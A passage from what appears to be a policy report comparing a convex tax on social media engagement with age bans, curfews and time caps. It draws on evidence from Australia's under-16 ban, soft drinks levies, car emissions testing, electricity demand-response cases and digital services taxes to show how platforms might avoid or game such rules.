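The last condition fails for anyone who splits their time between several apps. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, study a similar problem for polluting firms and find that the best schedule is steeper when the regulator is less certain about the industry's overall costs, and flatter when firms differ in ways the regulator can see.

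A tax also gives the authority information that a cap does not. If platforms cut heavy use sharply in response to a low rate, the authority learns that those minutes were worth little to them and can use this when revising the rate. Under a cap, Kaplow and Shavell argue, the authority dictates the quantity and so learns nothing about what it costs firms to comply.

### The argument for certainty

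Supporters of caps can reply that a limit controls harm with certainty and does not require an estimate of the harm's monetary value. A parliament can decide that 13-year-olds should not be on Instagram at two in the morning without agreeing on the monetary value of the harm each minute does. This is a serious advantage because so little is known about marginal harm.

The case for a cap is most persuasive where harm rises suddenly at a known point. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might attract too few, which would be disastrous, so it is better to order the number needed. Sleep may be a milder case, since if most of the harm to a teenager comes from use after midnight, a curfew is close to the ideal tax schedule.

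Caps can also be easier to check. Weitzman notes that prices are at a disadvantage when a regulator can cheaply test whether a firm has met a standard but can't measure its output continuously. A regulator could use a test account to see whether an app works for a 16-year-old at 1 a.m. To collect a tax, it has to trust or verify the count of every user's minutes.

Kaplow and Shavell argue that uncertainty about harm does not favour a cap. Expected harm already includes a small chance of very serious harm, so a tax can reflect it through high rates on the heaviest use. A cap also implies a price for each minute. Under a 110-minute limit, the regulator prices the 109th minute as if it were harmless and the 111th as if it were intolerable. Choosing the best limit takes more information than setting the convex tax, because the regulator has to weigh harm against the value of the minutes it forbids.

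A legislature doesn't have to find the best limit, though, and its members can vote for the same number for different reasons. This is probably a better argument for caps than the claim that they provide certainty, which depends on whether platforms and users obey them.

### Australia's under-16 ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, considers that the law covers ten major services, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Children and parents face no penalty, and people of any age can still watch whatever a platform shows without an account. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million. In June 2026, the government said it would double the maximum, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties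 for tech firms* (2026).

*Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by the regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months later. The first three rows of the table refer to the ten services.

| Share of children who | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on at least one | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used at least one in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
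| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Agreed that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the ban still had one. Few children had to work hard to get around the ban. Among all children with an account at three months, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% mentioned using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

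*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), published in *The BMJ*, surveyed 436 adolescents before the ban and 408 of them about three months into it. To isolate the law's effect, the study compared participants just under 16 with those just over, who should differ in little except whether the law applies to them. The estimated difference in daily use was about 5 percentage points. Only 87 participants were close enough to the age limit to count, so the 95% confidence interval ran from −92 to +83, which is compatible with almost any effect.

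Simple averages suggest the law may have had some effect. The share of 14- and 15-year-olds who used social media every day fell from 78% to 69%, while among those aged 16 and over it rose from 80% to 89%. The older group had only about 100 people, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison at the age limit may also understate the law's effect, since age checks are least reliable for people who are nearly 16. Still, more than 85% of under-16s were using the restricted platforms.

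Both studies found signs of substitution. Children told eSafety that they were using messaging apps and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the ban did not cover, rose from 17% to 22%. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, more participants reported an increase in messaging than a decrease, and the same was true of outdoor play.

These results come from a cap that platforms had barely implemented, so they are weak evidence of what full compliance would achieve. Barnes and colleagues contrast them with the UK's age checks on pornography sites, after which access to the sites fell by 30–50%. Both teams planned further surveys for late 2026, and eSafety will run another a year later.

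The change in norms is the most encouraging finding, although neither survey can show that the law caused it. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the number of people who join puts pressure on those who would rather stay away. A ban on accounts affects that number, unlike a tax that exempts the first hour of use.

The Australian experience also weakens the claim that caps are certain. In practice, a cap works like a tax whose rate above the limit is the fine a company expects to pay. Unlike a tax on minutes, a fine with a fixed maximum doesn't automatically grow with every account the company fails to remove. A tax with the same threshold for every user also wouldn't require platforms to check anyone's age.

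### Curfews and time limits

The UK's ban on under-16s is due to take effect in spring 2027, according to Popa-Wyatt. In July 2026, the government also announced a midnight to 6 a.m. curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds on platforms such as Instagram and Facebook (Digital Journal, *UK announces social media curfew for older teens*, 2026). Neither policy has produced results yet.

A curfew could complement a convex tax by keeping platforms from drawing older teenagers back just after midnight, when a daily tax might reset. It would not stop a platform from keeping them online until 11:59. A curfew would allow two hours on an app before bed, whereas a tax with a 60-minute threshold would charge the platform for the second hour.

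Several Asian countries restricted online games much earlier. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) mentions a 2003 Thai rule that barred young people from playing between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and a similar South Korean law from 2011. China's 2007 "fatigue" system instead required developers to reduce or stop in-game rewards after a player had spent a certain number of hours on a game. Of these rules, it is the closest to a convex tax because it made long sessions less compelling rather than locking players out.

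### Whether a cap changes the recommender

Popa-Wyatt argues that bans fail because they leave the recommender's objective unchanged. A platform that obeys an age limit can still run the same system on everyone else and make the same money from each of them. Popa-Wyatt describes a ban as a cap on the consumers' side of the market that leaves the production side the same. In an earlier article, however, Popa-Wyatt called the British ban the right response to part of the problem and proposed adding the exposure levy to it.

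As supporting evidence, Popa-Wyatt says that young Australians' attention has shifted to AI companions as well as messaging apps, but the claim about companions is wrong. Barnes and colleagues found that 23–40% of participants, depending on the age group, said they had spent less time with companions since the ban, while 8–12% said they had spent more.

The main argument is correct for age bans, but a daily time limit affects what a recommender gains from another minute. The table shows what one more minute is worth to the platform, in cents, using the worked schedule from the section on rates and advertising revenue of 1 cent a minute.

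| Minutes so far today | Age ban (adult user) | 110-minute cap | Convex tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 1 | Not allowed | −0.8 |

Under both the cap and the tax, the platform has no reason to keep someone past 110 minutes. But the cap doesn't weaken its incentive before that point, so a recommender trained under the cap would be optimized just as strongly as before to turn a 60-minute user into a 110-minute one. Under the tax, the recommender would get less reward for each minute after the first hour.

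A cap doesn't stop platforms from earning more from each minute, either. In the earlier advertising example, the tax reduced use to 87 minutes only because the app showed more advertisements. A cap of 87 minutes would have nearly the same result. The platform couldn't get more minutes, so it would add advertisements until any more would make users leave before the limit.

### How platforms might redesign around a limit

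The comparison so far assumes a fixed product, but a platform can redesign its product once it knows whether it faces a tax or a cap. *Prices vs. Quantities with Endogenous Cost Structure* (Storrøsten, 2014) shows that when firms choose their own cost structure, Weitzman's slopes alone can't determine whether a price or a tradable quantity limit is better.

Ichihashi and Kim model this kind of choice for social media. Each platform decides how addictive to be. A more addictive design makes the service less worthwhile to join but makes each extra minute more tempting once the user is there. The user sees the designs, decides which platforms to join and then divides up their time. In the example that Ichihashi and Kim use for their graphs, the payoff from a single platform is:

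payoff = 1 − e^(−(a − d)) − 0.5a

Here a is time spent, which we take to be in hours, and d now stands for addictiveness. The last term is the cost of the user's time.

Without addictive design, the user would choose 42 minutes and get a payoff of 0.15. A monopolist paid by the minute raises d to 0.31, and the user then spends 60 minutes and is no better off than without the platform. If the law limits use to 42 minutes, the platform gains nothing from addictive design, because the user would stay that long anyway. The cap therefore changes the platform's objective in this model, contrary to Popa-Wyatt's argument, and the user gets the full 0.15.

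The right cap is the user's baseline, which regulators can't observe. Setting the cap too low does less damage than setting it too high. A cap of 20 minutes gives a payoff of 0.12, while a cap of 50 minutes gives 0.08 because the platform makes its design addictive enough to fill the extra time. A cap of 60 minutes achieves nothing.

Competition complicates this. The table extends the same example to two platforms.

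| Rule with two platforms | Addictiveness | Minutes on each | User's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.31 | 60 | 0 |
| 83 minutes in total | 0.24 | 42 | 0.03 |
| 42 minutes on each | 0 | 42 | 0.31 |

Both limits allow roughly the same total time, but only the separate limits remove addictive design. Under a shared limit, each platform can still gain minutes by taking them from its rival. Ichihashi and Kim prove more generally that no limit on total time eliminates addictiveness when platforms compete, although some limit will reduce it if users have time to spare. Separate limits are also less intrusive, because they don't require a record that links each user's accounts.

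People can't achieve this by setting their own limits. One user's limit has no effect on how a platform designs a product for millions, so in the model nobody adopts one, even though everyone would benefit if all users did. Allcott and colleagues found that most people did use a time-limit tool when researchers offered it, presumably because it helped with self-control, which the model largely leaves out. The model also treats all users as alike and ignores how having friends on a platform makes it harder to leave. Nobody appears to have tested its predictions about time limits on a real platform.

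A convex tax would work as well as the separate caps in this example if its marginal rate reached the platform's revenue per minute at 42 minutes. Each platform would then lose money by holding the user any longer, so neither would make its design addictive. But if someone's own ideal was three hours, the cap would lock them out after 42 minutes, while the tax would let them stay and the platform would pay tax on the extra time.

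## Anticipating avoidance and manipulation of the threshold

The comparison with a cap assumed that a platform would respond to the tax by changing how long people use its service. The platform could also change how it counts their time, or steer them to a service that the law doesn't cover. No platform has yet faced a convex engagement tax, so the evidence on these responses comes from income taxes, soft drinks, cars and electricity markets.

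Under the worked schedule from the section on rates, a platform owes 81 cents for a user who spends 150 minutes a day on its app. If the platform made a real change, such as a milder feed that the user left after 110 minutes, the tax would fall to 25 cents. Relabelling could reduce the tax without changing the user's behaviour. For example, the platform would owe 16 cents if it counted only the 100 minutes in which the user touched the screen. Displacement would move half of the user's time to a second app with its own threshold. The platform would then owe 4.5 cents, although the user would still scroll for 150 minutes.

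An auditor could tell these responses apart by comparing the platform's figures with independent records, such as those from volunteers' phones.

| Response | Minutes the platform reports | Minutes on the app in phone records | Minutes on similar apps in phone records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | Fall | Fall | Little change |
| Relabelling | Fall | Little change | Little change |
| Displacement | Fall | Fall | Rise |

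Advertising records would also help check the reported minutes. If reported minutes fall by a third and the number of advertisements shown doesn't, the platform has either miscounted the minutes or shown more advertisements per minute.

The data will rarely be this clear, because one tax can cause all three responses at once. Waseem (2013) studied a reform in Pakistan using the records of everyone who filed an income tax return from 2006 to 2010. Some of the people affected earned less, while others moved income to a different tax base, changed the legal form of their business or left the formal economy. The reform also had significant negative effects on value-added tax, which an auditor who looked only at income tax would have missed.

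### Reading a pile-up at the threshold

When a tax rate jumps at a threshold, taxpayers who would otherwise end up slightly above it have a reason to stop there. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching, and they use its size to measure how strongly people respond to the tax.

The tariff in the opening section has a kink at 60 minutes, where the rate goes from zero to 1 cent. Suppose that without the tax, 1,000 of a platform's users would spend 60 minutes a day, another 1,000 would spend 61, and so on. The tax leads the platform to cut heavier use by 10 minutes. Someone who would have spent 75 minutes now spends 65. Those who would have spent between 60 and 70 all end up at about 60, because cutting their use any further would save no tax. The pile-up contains about 10,000 extra users, and dividing by 1,000 recovers the 10-minute response:

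response in minutes ≈ extra users at the kink / users expected at each minute

In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) looked for such pile-ups in American tax returns. He found a clear one around the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He found another at the income where income tax begins, and none at any other kink. In the 1999 version of the paper, he found more bunching among people who itemise their deductions, which gives them more ways to adjust their taxable income.

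Self-employed people report their own income, while employers report their employees' wages. Saez shows that a simple model of tax evasion can explain the pile-up at the credit's first kink, so many of these people may have chosen what to report rather than how much to work. A platform that reports its own count of minutes is in much the same position as the self-employed.

A notch, where the total tax bill jumps, should leave a gap in the distribution of users above the threshold as well as a pile-up below it. Suppose the platform earns 1 cent a minute and owes 50 cents once a user passes 60 minutes in a day. It keeps 60 cents if the user stops at 60 minutes but only 11 cents if the user stays for 61. It doesn't keep more than 60 cents until the user passes 110 minutes, so if it fully controlled people's use, nobody would stop between 60 and 110 minutes.

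In *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) use the people who remain just above a notch to estimate how many taxpayers can't or don't respond to it. If 60% of the expected users were still there, only 40% would have responded, and the pile-up below the notch would be about 2.5 times as large if everyone did. In Pakistan's income tax, they found large, sharp pile-ups below the notches, even though most taxpayers just above them stayed put and the underlying sensitivity to tax rates was modest. A notch gives such a strong incentive that even modest sensitivity can produce a big pile-up, so a crowd of users at 59 minutes wouldn't show that the platform had changed its feed much.

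All of these estimates require a guess about where people would have been without the tax. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021) show in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* that the results can be very sensitive to assumptions about differences between taxpayers that researchers can't see. A tax authority could obtain the distribution of minutes from before the tax, which would help, but it would still have to allow for other causes of bunching. For instance, people who set their own daily limits may favour round numbers, which would cause a pile-up at 60 minutes even without a tax.

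The shape of the pile-up can help an auditor judge whether it is genuine. A platform can make its feed easier to leave, but it can't choose the minute when someone puts the phone down, so a real change should produce a broad hump. A sharp spike at 59 minutes suggests that the platform either added a hard stop, which an auditor can check by using the app, or altered the count.

Another test is to look for ranges where only false reporting is profitable. Pakistani companies owe a minimum tax on turnover if their tax on profits would be lower. In Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, the switch between these taxes gives companies little reason to change their real business, but many bunch there, which points to evasion. The worked schedule has a similar range. Extra use stays profitable up to 110 minutes, so the platform has no reason to cut a user from 90 minutes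 to 60, but it would save 9 cents by reporting 60. A cluster of reported use at 60 minutes would be suspicious, though it might be the intended result under a tariff with a kink at that point.

### Sugar in soft drinks

The British Soft Drinks Industry Levy led to a cluster of drinks just below its sugar thresholds, as the government wanted. It took effect in 2018, two years after its announcement. Producers and importers pay nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml. As of March 2026, they paid 19.4p a litre on drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams, and 25.9p on drinks with 8 grams or more, according to *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Brogaard and Vyas, 2026). Each threshold is a notch, since crossing it raises the tax on the whole litre.

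Many drinks makers changed their recipes before the first payment was due. The British government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) estimates that about 65% of the drinks above 5 grams in 2015 had dropped below it by 2019. The levy raised £240 million in its first year, compared with a forecast of £520 million. Brogaard and Vyas find that drinks with 4.5 to 5 grams rose from 2% of litres before the levy to 10% afterwards. Drinks with more than 8 grams fell from 28% to 12%, so makers and buyers of very sugary drinks responded too.

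Sugar sold in drinks covered by the levy fell 39.8% between 2015 and 2024, even though the volume of those drinks rose 13.5%, according to official figures in Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction*. Sugar per litre therefore fell by almost half. Brogaard and Vyas attribute nearly 80% of the fall in sugar intake to new recipes and the rest to people switching drinks.

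The sugary drinks tax is the best precedent for a tax that changes a product instead of raising money. It was also easier to check than an engagement tax would be, because anyone can buy a bottle and test its sugar content, while the main record of a user's minutes is on the platform's servers.

Even here, the notches gave a maker at 4.9 grams no tax reason to go down to 3. The government will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams in January 2028 and extend the levy to milk-based drinks, and Brogaard and Vyas simulate the effects. Under their middle assumption about how readily people switch drinks, sugar from soft drinks falls by 2.06% if no maker changes a recipe, but by only 1.14% if the makers closest to the thresholds change theirs. A small recipe change removes little sugar, but it avoids the price rise that would have moved some buyers to diet drinks.

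Users of a free app would see no price rise, so that result doesn't carry over, but the platform would still have an incentive to deal with the easy cases. With the 50-cent notch, cutting a user from 65 minutes to 60 loses the platform 5 cents of advertising revenue and saves 50 cents of tax. Cutting a user from 240 minutes to 60 loses 180 cents and saves the same 50, so the platform would not try to reduce the heaviest user's time.

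### Car makers and the official test

European car makers responded less reassuringly to a similar incentive. The EU limited the average emissions of each company's new cars to 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, a standard that applied in full from 2015. The penalty was convex, rising from €5 per car for the first gram over the limit to €95 a gram.

In official tests, every carmaker met the emissions target by 2014. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, found that official emissions fell by 14% after the policy was announced, though carmakers hadn't moved to smaller cars or shifted sales towards cleaner models. Their technology seemed to be improving twice as fast as before, but only 30% of the extra improvement showed up on the road. The other 70% came from gaming, meaning improving a car's rating in the official laboratory test without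 reducing its emissions on the road. In Reynaert's simulation of the policy, actual emissions fall by 5%, against a target of 18%.

Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap between laboratory ratings and actual fuel use by comparing the ratings with independent fuel records from more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over 12 years. Reynaert (2020) reports in *The welfare impact of emission standards on the EU automobile market* that the gap was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but averaged more than 50% for 2014 models. An authority that checked only the ratings would have judged the policy a complete success. Reynaert calculates that better enforcement would have raised car prices but cut emissions by enough to make the standard worthwhile.

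Car makers in Japan made some cars heavier to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets, which drop in steps as weight rises. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) found that models cluster at the weights where the target drops. They estimate that makers added an average of 110 kilograms to 10% of vehicles. Nobody misreported anything, but heavier cars burn more fuel and do more damage in a collision. Ito and Sallee put the cost at around $1 billion a year.

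A tax threshold that depends on a second characteristic would invite the same kind of response. If teenagers have a lower threshold than adults, the platform saves tax by recording a 15-year-old as 18. If the law allows more time for educational videos, the platform has a reason to add a quiz to the end of a prank clip.

### Inflated baselines and the ratchet effect

A threshold based on each user's own history gives the platform another number to manipulate. Electricity markets have dealt with this problem for years. In demand-response programmes, a grid operator pays large customers to use less when power is short, so it must estimate how much they would otherwise have used. One method bases this estimate on the customer's use in the hours around the shortage.

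The Camden Yards baseball stadium in Baltimore took part in such a programme through a company called Enerwise. The US federal energy regulator's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (FERC, 2013) gives the agreed facts. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them in May 2009 to turn on everything they could before an event. Before a test that August, staff switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then powered them down 15 minutes before the test began. They also raised the stadium's electricity use before three real emergencies in 2010. On 24 September 2010, when the Orioles had no game, witnesses noticed that the lights were on and told the grid operator, PJM.

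The extra load earned no extra money. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers in the area beat their combined target by enough that the extra load wasn't needed. In 2010, PJM spotted the pattern before paying and insisted on a different baseline, under which the stadium still met its commitment. Enerwise still paid a $780,000 penalty and agreed to spend $500,000 on metering and control equipment, without admitting or denying a violation. The settlement also covered its registration of two backup generators that couldn't reliably run together, for which it gave up $20,726 in profit.

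A longer baseline period doesn't solve the problem. In 2012, FERC alleged that Lincoln, a paper company in New England, had turned down its own generators during the baseline period, which made it draw more power from the grid and raised its baseline. In a similar case at a mill in Rumford, FERC staff argued that the mill's routine use of its own generators after the baseline period had looked like a reduction in its demand for grid power. They recommended a $7.5 million penalty for CES, another company involved.

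A platform could inflate its baseline by showing fewer advertisements for a year. In the earlier example where advertisements drive people away, cutting advertising revenue from 2 cents a minute to 1.6 raises use from 100 to 120 minutes a day and costs the platform 8 cents per user a day. If the law then taxes use above that year's average at 1 cent a minute, the higher baseline saves the platform up to 20 cents per user a day for as long as it lasts. Lawmakers could take the baseline from a period before anyone proposed the tax, but it would soon be out of date. A uniform threshold avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on each platform's past use.

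Even a uniform threshold can create a ratchet effect, in which firms avoid improving because the authority tightens its target whenever they do. Suppose the threshold is 120 minutes a day, the tax is 1 cent for each minute above it, and a user spends 150 minutes a day on a platform. Cutting this to 130 would save the platform 20 cents a day in tax and cost it 15 cents in profit, for a net gain of 5 cents. If the authority responds a year later by lowering the threshold to 110, the tax rises by 10 cents, leaving the platform 5 cents a day worse off than if it had done nothing. A platform that looks more than two years ahead will therefore not make the cut.

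Platforms will try to hide how cheaply they could cut heavy use if they expect the authority to use that information. This weakens one of Kaplow and Shavell's arguments for a tax over a cap, that the authority learns from how firms respond.

The soft drinks levy now has this problem. The government cited producers' past success in changing recipes as evidence that they could go further, and producers accused it of "moving the goalposts". Brogaard and Vyas note that companies that had reformulated to just under 5 grams will have to pay to do it again, and that some may ignore the new threshold if they don't expect it to last. The government has promised no further changes during the current Parliament. An engagement tax could fix its schedule for longer, perhaps ten years, but the authority would then be unable to correct its first guesses about harm. Tying revisions to new evidence of harm,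 rather than to platforms' results, would be a reasonable compromise.

### How platforms might avoid the tax

Because the tax is convex, a platform can reduce its bill by dividing a user's minutes among several accounts, which would not work under a flat tax on every minute. Under the worked schedule, a user who spends 240 minutes on one account costs the platform 324 cents in tax. Splitting those minutes evenly between two accounts reduces the tax to 72 cents, and splitting them among four reduces it to zero. A platform could suggest a separate account for each hobby and let people switch between them with one tap. An auditor would see the number of accounts per phone rise, with one account going quiet as another starts.

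The law could require platforms to combine any accounts that they already link for advertising. A family sharing a tablet would then look like one very heavy user, and platforms would gain from linking accounts less carefully. A dishonest platform could also assign minutes to people who had never used it. Voltus, a demand-response company, agreed to pay $18 million in penalties and returned revenue to settle FERC's allegations that it had registered customers without their knowledge. It neither admitted nor denied the violations. Auditors could catch invented users by contacting a random sample of account holders, although this would be slow and intrusive.

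A company could also divide users' minutes among sister apps, for example by moving short videos out of its main app and claiming a fresh threshold for them. Apple tried something similar under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest digital services. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Apple Seeks to Challenge its Designation Under the DMA*, Apple argued that its App Store was five separate stores and its Safari browser three separate browsers, divided by type of device. The European Commission treated each as a single service when it designated them, according to a later judgment of the EU's General Court.

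An engagement tax could likewise add up each person's minutes on all services with the same owner. The company would have to link its users' accounts across apps, which is a smaller version of the privacy problem with personal thresholds. The rule would also disadvantage companies with several apps relative to single-app rivals, and a company could avoid the rule by selling an app.

The definition of a minute may be the easiest part to manipulate. Suppose the platform counts someone as active for only 30 seconds after each touch of the screen. If a user watches three-minute videos and swipes once between them, the platform would record a sixth of the true time, so 150 minutes would become 25. The law could instead count any minute in which the app is open on an unlocked screen or playing a video in a corner of it. This would sometimes tax the platform for a phone left on a table, but the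 error is probably small and fairly random.

Auditors could check the count by running the app on test phones for a known time. Electricity regulators are moving towards tougher tests of this kind. In November 2025, FERC accepted stricter testing rules for customers who promise to cut their demand on MISO's grid, according to the Troutman Energy Report. Experience with cars suggests that a company may perform well in the test and badly elsewhere, so records from volunteers' phones would be a better check. The authority would have to recruit several thousand people, keep replacing those who drop out and protect their data.

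A platform could avoid the threshold by letting people watch without signing in, because it would then have no daily total to report for them. An auditor would see logged-in minutes fall while server traffic held steady. The authority could require a count for each device, but people can reset their device identifiers. It could also charge a flat rate on every logged-out minute, but this would tax the platform even when someone follows a link to a two-minute news clip. Platforms may limit logged-out viewing anyway, because they know less about these viewers and can't target advertisements at them as precisely.

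The hardest response to address is a move to services the tax doesn't cover. The soft drinks levy exempted milk-based drinks from the start, and the government will have taken almost ten years to include them, with an allowance for the sugar that occurs naturally in milk. An engagement tax would face a similar dispute over messaging. The shift towards messaging after Australia's under-16 ban may be an improvement, since talking to friends seems to do less harm than scrolling. But a company could also put a feed of recommended videos inside its messaging app. A tax on time spent on any screen where a recommender chooses the items would cover that feed but not private conversations. Platforms would then have to record time on each screen separately, which would give them more chances to mislabel it.

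AI companions don't fit this definition, because they generate replies instead of choosing posts. So far, there is little evidence from Australia that restricting social media drives people towards them. But a tax could push companies towards offering companions if it covered time on the feed and not time with a companion. Lawmakers could tax companions on the same schedule, but they have even less evidence about how much companion use is harmful. They would also have to exempt tutors and work assistants, which would give companies a reason to present companions as tutors.

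## What digital services taxes show

Several countries already tax many of the companies that an engagement tax would cover. Their digital services taxes (DSTs) take a percentage of a large digital firm's gross revenue from users in the country. Governments adopted DSTs because these firms can earn a lot from a country's users while reporting little taxable profit there. Governments weren't trying to reduce time spent online, so DSTs provide better evidence about collecting a tax from platforms than about how a tax changes what platforms do.

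### How the taxes work

The British DST has applied since April 2020 to revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. A business group is liable if it earns more than £500 million a year from these services worldwide and more than £25 million of that from British users. It pays 2% of its British revenue above £25 million, so a liable group with £100 million of British revenue owes £1.5 million. Groups with very low profits can choose a lower rate, which the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022) gives as 80% of their operating margin. A group with a 1% margin would pay 0.8%, and one that made a loss would pay nothing.

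The table shows the rates and thresholds that applied when each tax began. These and Spain's receipts come from Langenmayr and Muddasani's *Navigating the Amazon* (2025). The British receipts come from Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026), and the French figure comes from Erculisse's *La taxe GAFAM pourrait passer de 3 % à 15 %* (2026).

| Country | Rate | Global revenue threshold | Domestic revenue threshold | Receipts |
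|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2% | £500 million | £25 million | £944 million (2025–26) |
| France | 3% | €750 million | €25 million | About €890 million a year |
| Spain | 3% | €750 million | €3 million | €279 million (2022) |
| Italy | 3% | €750 million | €5.5 million | – |

British receipts have grown quickly, from £358 million for the first year to £944 million, which at a rate of 2% implies about £47 billion of taxable revenue. Few companies pay the tax. In the first year 18 did, and five of them paid 90% of the total. By 2025–26 the number had risen to 32, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026).

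HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, spent only £6.3 million setting up the tax. Each group files one return a year and can use information it already has to work out where its users are. Deciding which revenue is taxable is sometimes harder. In an example from the National Audit Office, a social media platform that buys a game from a developer and resells it to users owes no DST on the sale, but if the platform lets users buy the game directly from the developer, its revenue from the sale is taxable.

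Officials also worried that foreign companies might refuse to pay. They considered blocking such companies' websites, or requiring a deposit before they could reach British users, but decided neither was necessary. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) says companies have promptly paid all the tax HMRC has identified as due.

### Repeals and new proposals

Canada's 3% DST became law in June 2024 and covered revenue back to 2022. A year later, the government announced during trade talks with the United States that it would drop the tax. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) repealed it retroactively and required refunds with interest. Canada had collected about C$647 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Set to Complete Refunds of Defunct Digital Services Tax* (2026). The refunds go to the platforms that paid the tax, although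 some had already charged advertisers and sellers for it.

India has also withdrawn its digital services taxes, ending a 2% levy on foreign online businesses in August 2024 and a 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025.

The European taxes were still in force in late 2026, but their future was in dispute. After an American tariff threat, the British government signalled in August that it might reconsider its DST (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). In the open letter *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (Tax Justice UK, 2026), campaigners ask the government to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. The EU is considering a 3% tax of its own to help fund its budget, though Ireland has threatened to block it (Guyot, 2026, *Taxe numérique européenne à 3%*).

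In France, the National Assembly's finance committee voted in October to raise the digital services tax rate from 3% to 15%, which would have increased receipts to nearly €4 billion. The full Assembly then rejected the increase (Musset, 2026, *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés*).

On 30 October, the Assembly voted for a tax that is closer to a tax on use, though the vote alone doesn't make it law. Le Monde Informatique's *Les députés votent une taxe sur les gigaoctets* describes it as a charge on companies that send out digital data. The rate would be 5.5 euro cents per gigabyte, according to Leduc (2026), in *Taxe sur les données internet*.

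If an hour of video used one gigabyte, this tax would cost the company about 0.09 cents a minute. But the company could halve the bill by compressing its videos, without shortening anyone's session. It would also owe almost nothing for a user who spent four hours reading angry text posts.

### Surcharges on advertisers and sellers

The companies that owe a DST have mostly tried to recover it from their customers. Amazon raised its fees for marketplace sellers by 3% in France and 2% in Britain, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank critical of DSTs. It also added a 3% fee in Canada, and one seller told Reevely (2025) that this cost as much each month as another employee. Apple raised the commission it charges app developers in France, Italy and Britain, according to an AFP report in The Local.

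Google began adding surcharges for advertisements shown in Britain and Austria in November 2020, and in France in May 2021, according to its *Jurisdiction-specific surcharges*. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe’s Digital Taxes* (2026) reports that Meta had absorbed the taxes but would start charging advertisers on 1 July 2026. The table uses Meta's rates as listed by Social Media Today and Google's rates from *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360*, which covers one of Google's advertising products.

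| Country | DST rate | Google's surcharge in late 2026 | Google's surcharge from January 2027 | Meta's surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| France | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Italy | 3% | 2.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Spain | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| UK | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A platform can still bear a digital services tax after adding a surcharge to advertisers' bills. Suppose every British advertiser has a fixed budget of £100. After Meta adds a 2% surcharge, each advertiser spends £98.04 on advertisements and £1.96 on the surcharge. Meta still receives £100 and pays £2 of it in tax, just as it would have without the surcharge. If Meta has the same number of advertisements to sell, their price before the surcharge falls by about 2%, and advertisers get as many as before. Researchers therefore need to know how prices and spending changed to determine who bears the tax.

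### Amazon's fees and prices

Langenmayr and Muddasani collected the fees Amazon published for storing, packing and delivering other sellers' goods in five countries from December 2017 to February 2022. France, Italy, Spain and the UK introduced DSTs during this period and Germany didn't, so the economists could compare fees in countries with and without the tax.

On average, each percentage point of DST raised these fees by 0.5%, which suggests that Amazon passed on about half of the tax. But the result depends on the statistical method, and estimates of the average effect of having a DST range from 2% to 5%. The table gives the country estimates from one method that allows for the different starting dates, and the later change in the price of a typical product before value-added tax.

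| Country | DST rate | Rise in Amazon's fees | Rise in a typical product's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2% | 6.8% | £0.12–0.25 |
| France | 3% | 2.5% | €0.25–0.53 |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% | €0.36–0.57 |
| Italy | 3% | 1.6%, not statistically significant | – |

In a revised version of the paper, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) conclude that in most countries the fees rose by roughly the full amount of the tax.

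Researchers measured the effect on shoppers by comparing Amazon's prices with outside sellers' prices for the same product. Outside sellers who used Amazon's warehouses paid the higher fees, while Amazon's own retail sales weren't subject to the digital services tax (DST). After the tax began, the outside sellers' prices rose by 0.8–2.6% relative to Amazon's. In Britain, France and Spain, this increase cost shoppers between 1.1 and 2.7 times as much as Amazon paid in DST on the sales.

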